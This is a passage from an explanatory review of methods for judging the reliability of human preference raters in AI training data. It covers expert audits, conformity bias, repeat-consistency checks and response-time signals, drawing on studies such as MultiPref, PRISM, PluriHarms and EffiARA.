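Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence one label gives for telling the two kinds of rater apart. When *p* = 0.7, a fully careful rater picks the first response 70% of the time and a rater with η = 0.8 picks it 66% of the time. That makes *D* about 0.0037, so the limit falls to 10% only after the inspector has seen about 430 labels.

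To apply the limit to real data, Liu and colleagues took the value of *p* for each comparison from the dataset where it was available and otherwise estimated it with a public preference model. The 100 to 500 labels per rater mentioned earlier are for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, while Skywork needed far fewer. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit could require an expert to re-label several hundred per rater. Liu and colleagues observe that a company that can afford this could have the experts label the data in the first place, though it would then need a way to assess the experts.

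These figures are optimistic. The calculation assumes the inspector knows the true value of *p* for every comparison, whereas a real expert knows only their own opinion. In the example with *p* = 0.7, the theoretical minimum is about 430 labels. An expert who always knew which response most careful people prefer would need about 1,470, and one who answers like any other careful person would need about 10,300. Even the first expert needs more than 430 because the formula gives only a minimum, and possibly no actual test reaches it. The main results also set the target at full commitment. A target of 95% is closer to the penalty threshold, so it takes more labels to tell the two apart.

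Liu and colleagues suggest checking raters against their own earlier answers instead, which removes differences in taste between people.

### Experts and ordinary raters in MultiPref

An expert audit assumes that experts share a standard and that this standard differs from the one ordinary raters already apply. Researchers can check both assumptions with MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each comparison has two labels from ordinary raters and two from experts, meaning people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

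*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts judging a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Raters could also call a tie, so many of these splits may be between a tie and a preference. The result still contradicts the dataset creators' assumption that raters within each group would not vary.

Jha measured disagreement between the groups on the 2,885 comparisons, a minority of the dataset, where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two ordinary raters. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst turns a split between two raters into a single label.

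These differences do not show that the experts were right, because MultiPref has no independent answer key. Hiring different experts can also change the answer key about as much as replacing experts with ordinary raters. Jha also looked at MT-Bench, where some comparisons have labels from both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. On comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups differed on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

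The reasons for disagreement in MultiPref also limit what an expert can settle. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues analysed, errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases, length in 38% and unclear prompts in 20%. A chemist can say with authority that a reaction is impossible, but their training gives them no special insight into how long an answer should be.

Replacing the experts with an AI model would not give a neutral standard either. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed more with the ordinary raters than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

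Experts and ordinary raters still ranked the six AI models in MultiPref in the same order. Individual differences can cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but they may not in a rater's quality score, which depends on the few dozen or few hundred labels that one expert checked.

### The conformity objection

Critics argue that agreement-based scores reward conformity. In the formula, this problem appears when *c* is negative. Suppose careful members of some group prefer the first response with probability 0.7 and experts prefer it with probability 0.3. A fully careful member agrees with the expert 42% of the time, while a rater who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time, so taking more care lowers the score.

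Few groups disagree with experts on most items, but even occasional disagreement can make a careful rater score no better than a careless one. Suppose mainstream raters have a *c* of 0.64 on every comparison. Raters from a minority group have the same *c* on four comparisons in five, but on the fifth they lean the other way, with a *c* of −0.64. Their average is 0.384, and a fully careful member of the group agrees with the expert 69.2% of the time. A mainstream rater who guesses on 40% of items gets the same score, so a system that weights raters by expert agreement gives both the same weight.

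Raters' backgrounds affect their labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites research in which politically conservative raters were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025) reviews cases in which raters unfamiliar with African-American English marked friendly phrases in it as hateful. The people who know the dialect are the experts in such cases, and scoring them against outsiders' labels would give less weight to the raters who understood the text.

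Cui and colleagues also describe hate-speech classifiers trained on American labels and then applied to translated Korean and Arabic texts. F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by up to 42%, and the classifiers missed up to four times as many hateful texts. The review attributes this to the original labels, although translation errors may have contributed. Most of this evidence concerns offensive language, and raters' backgrounds may matter less in other tasks, such as comparing two explanations of photosynthesis.

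A developer that selects raters by agreement with its own researchers may also get a demographically narrow group. In a voluntary survey of InstructGPT's raters, about 53% of respondents came from South-East Asia and 17% from the United States, and 75% were under 35. Only 19 people answered, and the figures don't show whether the screening caused the imbalance.

Individual raters also differ in stable ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied a dataset in which the same four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. A classifier given one answer and its explanation identified the rater 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. With 50 answers from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Random clicking would not produce such a recognisable pattern, but the classifier could also use writing habits,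 such as the length of explanations, so the result is weaker evidence that the judgements themselves were stable.

### What filtering by agreement removes

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether agreement-based scores find careless raters or merely unusual ones. They needed datasets that kept the labels of known spammers, raters who had failed the original teams' quality checks. After considering 22 datasets, they found two. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the safety of 350 conversations. The other was a survey that asked 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers, about their work.

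Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with three established methods, one of which was a rater's average kappa with everyone else, then removed the lowest scorers a few at a time. On DICES-350, two of the methods did better than keeping everyone, as long as only a few raters were removed. On the survey, no method sorted spammers from genuine raters more accurately than keeping everyone did. Once more than about 5% of raters were removed, the average of the remaining labels moved away from the genuine raters' average. The researchers conclude that the methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

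Most spammers gave labels that looked statistically like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. On a subjective task, someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with others more often than a thoughtful dissenter. In preference labelling, shuffling the order of responses makes this strategy harder, though a rater could still pick the longer response every time without reading either.

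These methods compare raters with one another, so their results don't directly apply to expert audits. An expert who knows the subject may side with a well-informed minority against a careless majority. On questions of taste, though, an expert audit has the same weakness, because it measures conformity to one person instead of a group.

One remedy is to score raters against people like themselves. NUTMEG, a statistical model built by Ivey and colleagues, estimates a separate right answer for each group of raters on each item, along with each rater's reliability. In a test on 150 simulated raters, 80% were in a majority group and 20% in a minority. NUTMEG's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one right answer for everyone. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods became worse at recovering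 the minority's answers.

The simulation suited NUTMEG because all careful members of a group held the same view, as its model assumes. Views vary more within real groups. The developer also has to know who belongs to which group and which groupings matter for the task.

### When experts see more

Defenders of expert audits can reply that some disagreements are mistakes and that experts make fewer of them. If one of two proofs contains a false step and a rater prefers it because it reads better, that preference is a mistake, not a minority view that the reward model should learn.

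Experts may have an advantage even in areas that seem to depend on personal feeling. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowd workers judged supportive conversations. In one set of conversations, crowd workers sometimes read a reply in opposite ways, with one finding it dismissive and another finding that it validated the speaker's feelings, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

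However, some disagreement among crowd workers comes from the texts themselves rather than from carelessness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 people in the United States labelled texts that human reference coders had also labelled. The crowd workers agreed with the reference coders less often than those coders agreed with one another. But two randomly chosen crowd labels for the same text were 10 percentage points more likely to differ when the reference coders had disagreed about it than when they had been unanimous.

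Whether an expert's label can serve as a standard depends on the question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) uses a scale with three kinds of judgement. "Manifest" content is directly observable, like a word count. Guidelines can define "latent pattern" content well, though reasonable people will still disagree about some cases. Judging "latent projective" content requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs. The table applies the scale to preference labelling, with invented examples.

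| Kind of judgement | Example | Likely meaning of a disagreement with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Which response stays under 100 words? | The rater made a mistake |
| Latent pattern | Which summary leaves out a major point? | A mistake or an ambiguous case, so ask a second expert |
| Latent projective | Which joke is funnier? | The two people have different tastes |

Expert agreement is a reasonable basis for weighting raters in the first row and much of the second. It suits mathematics, code and factual accuracy, and medical or legal advice where professional knowledge can settle the question. It is a poor basis for weighting raters on humour, tone, length or political balance.

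Differences between experts can show where a task belongs on this scale. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. Without any examples, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 34% of the time and another's only 2%. It imitated the experts better on qualities visible in the proposal than on those that required outside knowledge or value judgements. Giving the model the experts' stated criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. The model was small and may have used the criteria badly, but Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't put all of their judgement into words. If so, raters can't learn the whole standard from written guidelines, and an audit may penalise them for not following rules that nobody told them.

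Experts can also agree closely and still set a poor standard, because strict guidelines can make them consistent without making them right about what people think. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their coders agree. They succeeded, but their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

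A single preference label often mixes several kinds of judgement, since one response may be more accurate and the other more pleasant to read. Developers can separate these judgements by asking more than one question. MultiPref's raters gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as an overall choice. A developer could then base a rater's score only on agreement with experts about truthfulness, so that a rater who spots the same factual errors as the expert but prefers shorter answers would lose no weight.

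## Does a rater who stays consistent over time give better labels?

Repeat consistency avoids the problem of differing tastes because it compares each rater only with themselves. The developer shows some items a second time and can score the results without an expert or a correct answer.

Keeping a steady pace or quality of work across sessions is different from labelling repeated items consistently. A rater may become much faster over a month and still give each repeated item the same label as before.

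### What a repeated item reveals

In the coin-toss model, two guesses match half the time. Two careful answers from the same person usually match, but people do change their minds, so Liu and colleagues add a parameter δ. With probability δ, a careful rater's second answer is no better than a coin toss. Half of those tosses match the first answer anyway, so two careful answers differ with probability δ/2. For a rater with commitment level η, this gives

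$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \eta\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) + (1-\eta)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

When δ = 0, this is the gold-item formula. The table shows how many repeated items a developer needs to tell η = 1 from η = 0.8, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

| δ | Repeat consistency if η = 1 | Repeat consistency if η = 0.8 | Repeats needed |
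|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 89.2% | 57 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| 0.54 | 73% | 68.4% | about 1,060 |
| 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,870 |

The formula for expert agreement was ½ + *c̄*η/2, which is the same as the formula for repeats except that *c̄* replaces 1 − δ. A repeat therefore gives more information about η than an expert check whenever 1 − δ is greater than *c̄*, meaning that careful raters agree with themselves more often than with the expert. In the summarisation example, where *c̄* was 0.46, they would have to repeat their own answers more than 73% of the time. A repeat is also cheaper because it uses a rater's time instead of an expert's.

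The model assumes that a rater who takes care over an item does so both times they see it. If raters instead decided separately each time whether to take care, both answers would be careful with probability η² rather than η. With δ = 0, a rater with η = 0.8 would then repeat 82% of labels, and the formula would estimate their commitment as 0.64. The formula would still rank raters correctly, but it would put a rater with η = 0.89 below a penalty threshold of 0.8.

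### How often careful people change their minds

Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small and set it to 0.02 in one illustration. Whether that is realistic depends on why careful people disagree about a comparison. Suppose 70% of them prefer the first response. If these are always the same people, each person repeats their own answer and δ is 0. If instead everyone wavers, choosing the first response with probability 0.7 on each occasion, two answers from one person match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which makes 1 − δ equal to 0.16. An expert who judges like any other careful person has the same value of *c*, so repeats lose their statistical advantage in this case.

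A small test suggests that people often change their preferences within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

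If all ten were fully careful, a rate of 68% would imply a δ of about 0.64, far above 0.02. However, the same rate fits people who never change their minds but guess on 64% of items, because repeats measure only the product η(1 − δ). The scale also included "about the same", so some changes may have been to a tie. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers responded by using only the "much better" pairs to test their reward model. They used repeats to decide which labels to trust, without scoring individual raters.

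Longer gaps and harder judgements can lower consistency further, even for experts. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's own labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had designed the labelling scheme. Three families of AI models reached 0.50 to 0.85, but their runs were almost simultaneous. Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels may indicate that a supposedly human rater is using an AI model. One expert is weak evidence for such a test, but the result shows that a low repeat score need not mean carelessness.

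### Passing without reading

A rater who always picks the first response will repeat every label when shown the same pairs again. Reversing the order of the responses the second time exposes this habit, because the rater then contradicts every earlier choice, but it doesn't catch someone who always picks the longer response. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then scored some pairs again after a substantial delay with the responses swapped. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning.

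Raters may also remember what they chose, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing at least 20 other items before repeating one, and repeating it in a different session if possible. They suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each rater's work. In their example, a project buying 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds 500 repeats for $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough for a reliable score, but this seems optimistic, because a test that short, like a 20-item gold test, can identify only the worst guessers.

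Repeat consistency also can't detect a stable misunderstanding. If the guidelines use "helpful" to mean that a response solves the user's problem, a rater who takes it to mean "full of information" may give the same wrong labels every time.

### One greeting, three scores

To find out how inconsistent raters are in practice, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had judged the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Both datasets contain scores rather than choices between two responses.

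The search used a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two prompts counted as similar if the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 for identical lists, was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice. A rater's scores for two similar prompts counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

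| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items scored by one rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

With the same threshold, 54.9% of a much larger pool of PRISM pairs were inconsistent. None of the PRISM rates is a good estimate of how often raters contradict themselves, because the search matched prompts but not responses, and a rater who scores two different responses differently may simply think one is better. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses.

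The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the team judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so their scores should differ. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of their score differences were above 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters on average scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other, so many may have seen a real difference. A single researcher had decided which prompts were equivalent.

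The cleanest evidence is 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings in PRISM, in which the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. In the most striking example, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The team sorted the 44 pairs into four categories.

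| Category | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 (57%) | "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
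| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A model agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The term "non-attitude" comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested they had no opinion.

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data, because the team chose the 44 pairs for their inconsistency. The categories also depend partly on the content, because the team classed an inconsistency as a non-attitude when it could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. A bored rater who moved the slider at random could produce the same scores as someone with no preference. Ghafouri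 and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but it could still explain individual cases.

If a rater was inconsistent because they were careless, their other labels are suspect too, which is a reason to give them less weight. But if the inconsistency was over a greeting that nobody could have a stable view of, the developer should drop the greeting and leave the rater's score alone.

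### What filtering by inconsistency changed

Ghafouri and colleagues built the filter that flipped 18.6% of the majority harm judgements in PluriHarms by comparing each rater's scores on similar prompts, because the dataset has no repeated items. They had three AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores varied about as much within themes as across the whole set.

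This ratio is a questionable measure of reliability. A theme such as self-harm can include both a question about prevention and a request for dangerous instructions. A careful rater would score these far apart, and so could look inconsistent.

The filter also tends to keep stricter raters. The more consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's, so removing the less consistent raters makes more prompts count as harmful. The team takes this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, but it could equally mean that the filter removes people with a more lenient view.

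The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the simulation, the team repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if the majority scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 18.7%, so the published 18.6% may combine both comparisons.

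Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. They found that inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear divide between good and bad raters. Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of this variation. A developer would therefore have to measure each rater's consistency directly, and any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

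### EffiARA: agreement with oneself and with others

The EffiARA system weights raters using their consistency when they label the same items again. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024) tested it with six computer science students in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*. The students read posts about Russia's war in Ukraine alongside known false claims and decided whether each post spread the claim, debunked it or did neither.

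Each student shared some items with four of the others and labelled 240 items alone. After a two-week break, the student labelled half of those 240 again. EffiARA uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, to measure agreement. It scores each rater by a weighted average of their agreement with themselves and their agreement with others. It can repeat the calculation so that agreement with a reliable rater counts for more, and it rescales the scores to average 1. The scores are then used to weight the training examples.

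The students agreed with themselves (average alpha 0.71) more than with one another (0.59), which the case for repeats depends on. But the more self-consistent students tended to agree less with the others, with a correlation of about −0.95 across all six. The most self-consistent student agreed least with the others, and the least self-consistent agreed most. Six people are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that a group would consider steady raters accurate. The most self-consistent student may have settled on a personal reading of the guidelines.

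Cook and colleagues then trained two language models to detect misinformation, using either a single answer for each item or "soft" labels, which spread probability over the possible answers according to the raters' confidence. The table gives the F1 scores, where higher is better.

| Model and type of label | Equal weights | Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
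| TwHIN-BERT, single answers | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.677 |
| TwHIN-BERT, soft labels | 0.691 | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Llama, single answers | 0.738 | 0.726 | 0.751 | 0.726 |
| Llama, soft labels | 0.730 | 0.724 | 0.732 | 0.756 |

Combining both measures gave the best result with soft labels, but with single answers it did worse than equal weights. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. For TwHIN-BERT, the best result was significantly better than equal weights with single answers (p = 0.008), but the two differed in label type as well as weights. The same comparison for Llama was not significant (p = 0.675).

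The combined weights were also almost equal, ranging only from 0.96 to 1.04, because the two measures largely cancelled each other out. Such small differences seem unlikely to account for a gain of nearly five points in F1.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) reports a second use, in a project on how Chinese news stories frame events. Replacing one low-scoring rater with a high-scoring one raised average agreement between raters from 0.396 to 0.465. Some increase was almost guaranteed because the score depends partly on agreement with other raters, and the increase doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate.

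### Does quality drift over months?

Raters who do the same task for months might become less accurate as they tire or learn how little effort they can get away with. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for such a decline in three large projects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The projects ran for three to nine months, and workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's answers. The researchers measured accuracy against other workers' majority votes.

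| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical worker's accuracy changed by only about three percentage points in either direction, so early work was a good guide to later work. On the question-writing task, a worker's average over the first five tasks predicted accuracy in the final tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming every worker was average. Each task contained 14 questions with answers, so the prediction used about 70 judged items, far more than a short gold test contains.

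Pace was much less stable than accuracy. Workers who checked answers sped up by about 25%, from about 4.5 seconds per item to below 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. A score that rewarded a stable pace would have penalised these workers for improving. Practice normally makes people gradually faster, though a sudden change within a session might still be worth investigating.

The accuracy figures cover only workers who completed at least 100 tasks, between 5% and 25% of the workforce depending on the task. The figures may therefore look stable partly because less accurate workers left early. Hata and colleagues saw this happen in a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, who had to reach either 70% or 96% accuracy to be paid. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% under both standards, but of the 267 workers who faced the higher standard and could see their own score, 200 stopped after falling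 below it.

Accuracy scores also failed to detect some workers' loss of effort. About 7% of the long-term workers who described images drifted into writing generic phrases that were true of almost any picture, and other workers still marked them as correct. Preference raters could similarly settle on a rule such as "pick the longer response". They would work at a steady pace and give the same answer to most repeated items, and their accuracy on gold items would also stay high where the longer response is usually better.

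## Are fast labels worse labels?

In the study by Hata and colleagues, raters who sped up by 25% stayed just as accurate. But a very short response time can be a sign that the rater didn't read both responses. Adults usually read English at roughly 250 words a minute. At that speed, the two responses in the necklace comparison described earlier, with 356 and 53 words, take about 98 seconds to read. A rater who picks one after ten seconds has had time to read about 40 words, too few to finish even the shorter response.

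A fast label can be correct, since a rater may guess right or see from the opening line that a response ignores the question. But raters paid per item have a reason to hurry. In *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*, Eickhoff and de Vries (2012) describe a significant share of online workers as mainly interested in giving quick, generic answers to earn more.

Researchers also watch for very quick answers in surveys, where they call it speeding, and in educational tests, where they call it rapid guessing. Test questions have correct answers, so researchers can check whether quick answers are right more often than chance. Most survey questions don't, so researchers look for indirect signs of carelessness, such as choosing the same option all the way down a page. In preference labelling, researchers can use the first check on gold items, which have known correct answers, but they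 have to look for indirect signs on matters of taste.

Response time includes reading, deciding and clicking. *User Performance Indicators In Task-Based Data Collection Systems* (Chamberlain and O'Reilly, 2014) tried to separate these stages in *Phrase Detectives*, an online game in which players decide what a highlighted phrase refers to, such as whether "his" means Jon. Players took longer when there was more text on the screen, and each extra click typically added two to four seconds. On the game's own website, almost a third of responses took two seconds or less, which suggests spam. The Facebook version had almost no responses that fast, but it also loaded more slowly. Chamberlain and O'Reilly concluded that response times from ordinary logs may be accurate enough only to filter out extreme cases.

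### Fast raters, fast labels and easy items

The claim that fast labels are worse can refer to three different comparisons:

- **Fast and slow raters.** Do people who usually work quickly give worse labels than people who usually work slowly? The answer matters for rater weights.
- **Fast and slow labels by one rater.** Is a label worse when a rater gives it more quickly than usual? The answer matters for weighting single labels.
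- **Easy and hard items.** Do the items that people answer quickly get more accurate labels than the items they take longer over? The answer describes the items, so it is no reason to change anyone's weight.

Mixing them up can reverse the result. The table shows an invented rater who labels 100 easy and 100 hard items.

| Items | Fast labels that are right | Slow labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
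| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 12 of 20 (60%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All | 84 of 100 (84%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

Hurrying makes this rater less accurate on both easy and hard items. But the rater's fast labels are nine points more accurate overall than the slow ones, because most of the fast labels are on easy items.

Difficulty affects response times. In a visual comparison task described in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equal and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. *ResponseRank* lists other influences, including text length, fatigue, experience, boredom and pay. Its method therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as the labels from one rater or one session, which removes differences in personal speed but not in difficulty.

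### Are fast raters less accurate?

One team had to decide whether to keep an unusually fast rater. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each judged 60 pairs of stories on six qualities. Each story was roughly 500 words long. The raters' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish both stories in 108 seconds, the fastest rater would have had to read about 555 words a minute, with no time left to enter scores.

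The researchers kept the fastest rater's labels, partly because the rater was an English major and professional reader, and partly because the rater's pace stayed steady. Neither reason is strong, since someone can skim at a steady pace and few professional readers take in every word at that speed. An earlier version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also reports that dropping this rater changed the results about as much as dropping much slower ones. The fastest rater therefore didn't have an unusual effect on the results, but the check doesn't measure accuracy, and one fast rater among seven is too few for a general conclusion.

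*Phrase Detectives* provides better evidence because two language experts had marked the correct answers in five of its documents. Chamberlain and O'Reilly took 122 phrases that some players had got right and others wrong, and compared the average times for each phrase. Wrong answers took an average of 12.8 seconds, and right answers took 10.1. When players endorsed someone else's answer, they took 17.7 seconds if it was wrong and 13.5 if it was right. When they rejected an answer, the difference was not significant.

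Differences in difficulty between phrases can't explain this result, because it compares answers to the same phrase. Players who understood the task probably saw the answer quickly, while others hesitated and still got it wrong. Quick spam would lower the average time for wrong answers, so the gap among genuine players may be even larger. However, these were among the first documents players finished, and many early players were enthusiasts, testers or colleagues of the developers. In a paid project, quick answers may come from people who care less about getting them right.

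### The right speed depends on the item

Raters can be less accurate when they work very fast or very slowly. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues studied labels that Demartini, Difallah and Cudré-Mauroux had collected in 2012 for the ZenCrowd system. Raters earned one cent per label for judging whether a linked database entry was relevant to a name from a news article. Expert editors supplied the correct answers.

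| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 74 | 25 |
| Labels | 12,190 | 11,205 |
| Overall accuracy | 77.0% | 67.8% |
| Response times with better results | 80 to 1,500 seconds | 80 to 600 seconds |

Venanzi and colleagues found, as the original team had, that the fastest and slowest labels had lower precision (the share of accepted links that were relevant) and lower recall (the share of relevant links that raters accepted). They used these measures instead of accuracy because about 78% of the links were irrelevant, so someone who rejected every link without looking would have been slightly more accurate than the average American rater. Very long times may include breaks, because the clock started when a rater accepted the task.

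These results pool labels from different raters and items, so they don't show whether a given rater is less accurate when working faster. A few careless raters who worked quickly could explain the lower accuracy of the fastest labels.

The pattern also changed when Venanzi and colleagues looked at single items. They correlated time with accuracy for each of 13 relevant links that had more than ten labels. Longer times went with significantly better labels on three links and significantly worse labels on two. The other eight showed no significant relationship. Each result is rough because there were so few labels per link, but chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one significant result in 13.

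The benefit of extra time seemed to depend on the item. "Southern Avenue" is an ambiguous name, so raters might need to open the link and read the entry. For "Switzerland", the link's address was enough, and the most precise labels from Indian raters came after 5 to 20 seconds. A developer who applied the 80-second figure from the pooled data to every item would have treated these labels as suspect.

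### How much did speed help MSWEEM?

Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, tested whether records of raters' behaviour could improve a model's predictions. Their system, MSWEEM, predicted whether players of the board game *Diplomacy* thought a message from another player was a lie. Four smaller models first estimated whether the message discussed a move, gave reasons, shared information or built rapport. MSWEEM multiplied these estimates by a measure of the labelling work and based its prediction on the results. One measure was work time, or how long raters spent on a task. Another was throughput, the number of tasks they had completed, which the team used as a sign of fatigue.

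Ng and colleagues report an average improvement of 14%, but this figure uses the best-performing measure for each type of model. In some cases that was agreement between raters, which doesn't measure speed. The table shows the effect of work time alone. The scores are macro-F1, which counts the rare answer as much as the common one.

| Type of model | Without rater data | With work time | Change |
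|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.380 | 0.487 | +0.107 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.494 | +0.038 |
| LSTM-Attention | 0.340 | 0.487 | +0.147 |
| BiLSTM | 0.326 | 0.329 | +0.003 |
| BERT | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 0.487 | 0.332 | −0.155 |
| XLNet | 0.487 | 0.311 | −0.176 |

The average change across the seven models is slightly below zero, and even the large gains mean little. One of the two possible answers was correct for 95.1% of messages, and a model that always gives that answer scores 0.487. Using work time raised two poor models only to about that score. The LSTM did slightly better, at 0.494, but using agreement between raters raised both the LSTM and the CNN to 0.553.

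The team also predicted which Reddit comments would be popular. A work-time measure raised one model's score on this task from 0.285 to 0.475. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 0.449.

Work time was almost unrelated to agreement between raters on the *Diplomacy* messages, with a correlation of 0.04. Throughput was much more strongly related, with a correlation of −0.44, so agreement was lower on messages whose raters had completed more tasks. MSWEEM averaged these measures over all the raters of a message, so it can't show whether a short work time came from a hurried rater or an easy message.

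In another experiment, people judged the grammar of short political arguments. Raters with Amazon's "Master's" qualification, which is partly a reward for good work, took 378 seconds on average, while ordinary raters took 1,336. Fast raters can evidently still earn a reputation for quality. It is unclear whether faster Master's raters did better or worse than slower ones, because Ng and colleagues describe the result in opposite ways. The main text links lower agreement with the group to faster work, but a figure caption links it to slower work.

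### When raters speed up with practice

Comparing raters with their own earlier work controls for differences between fast and slow people. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026), 25 people looked for persuasion techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

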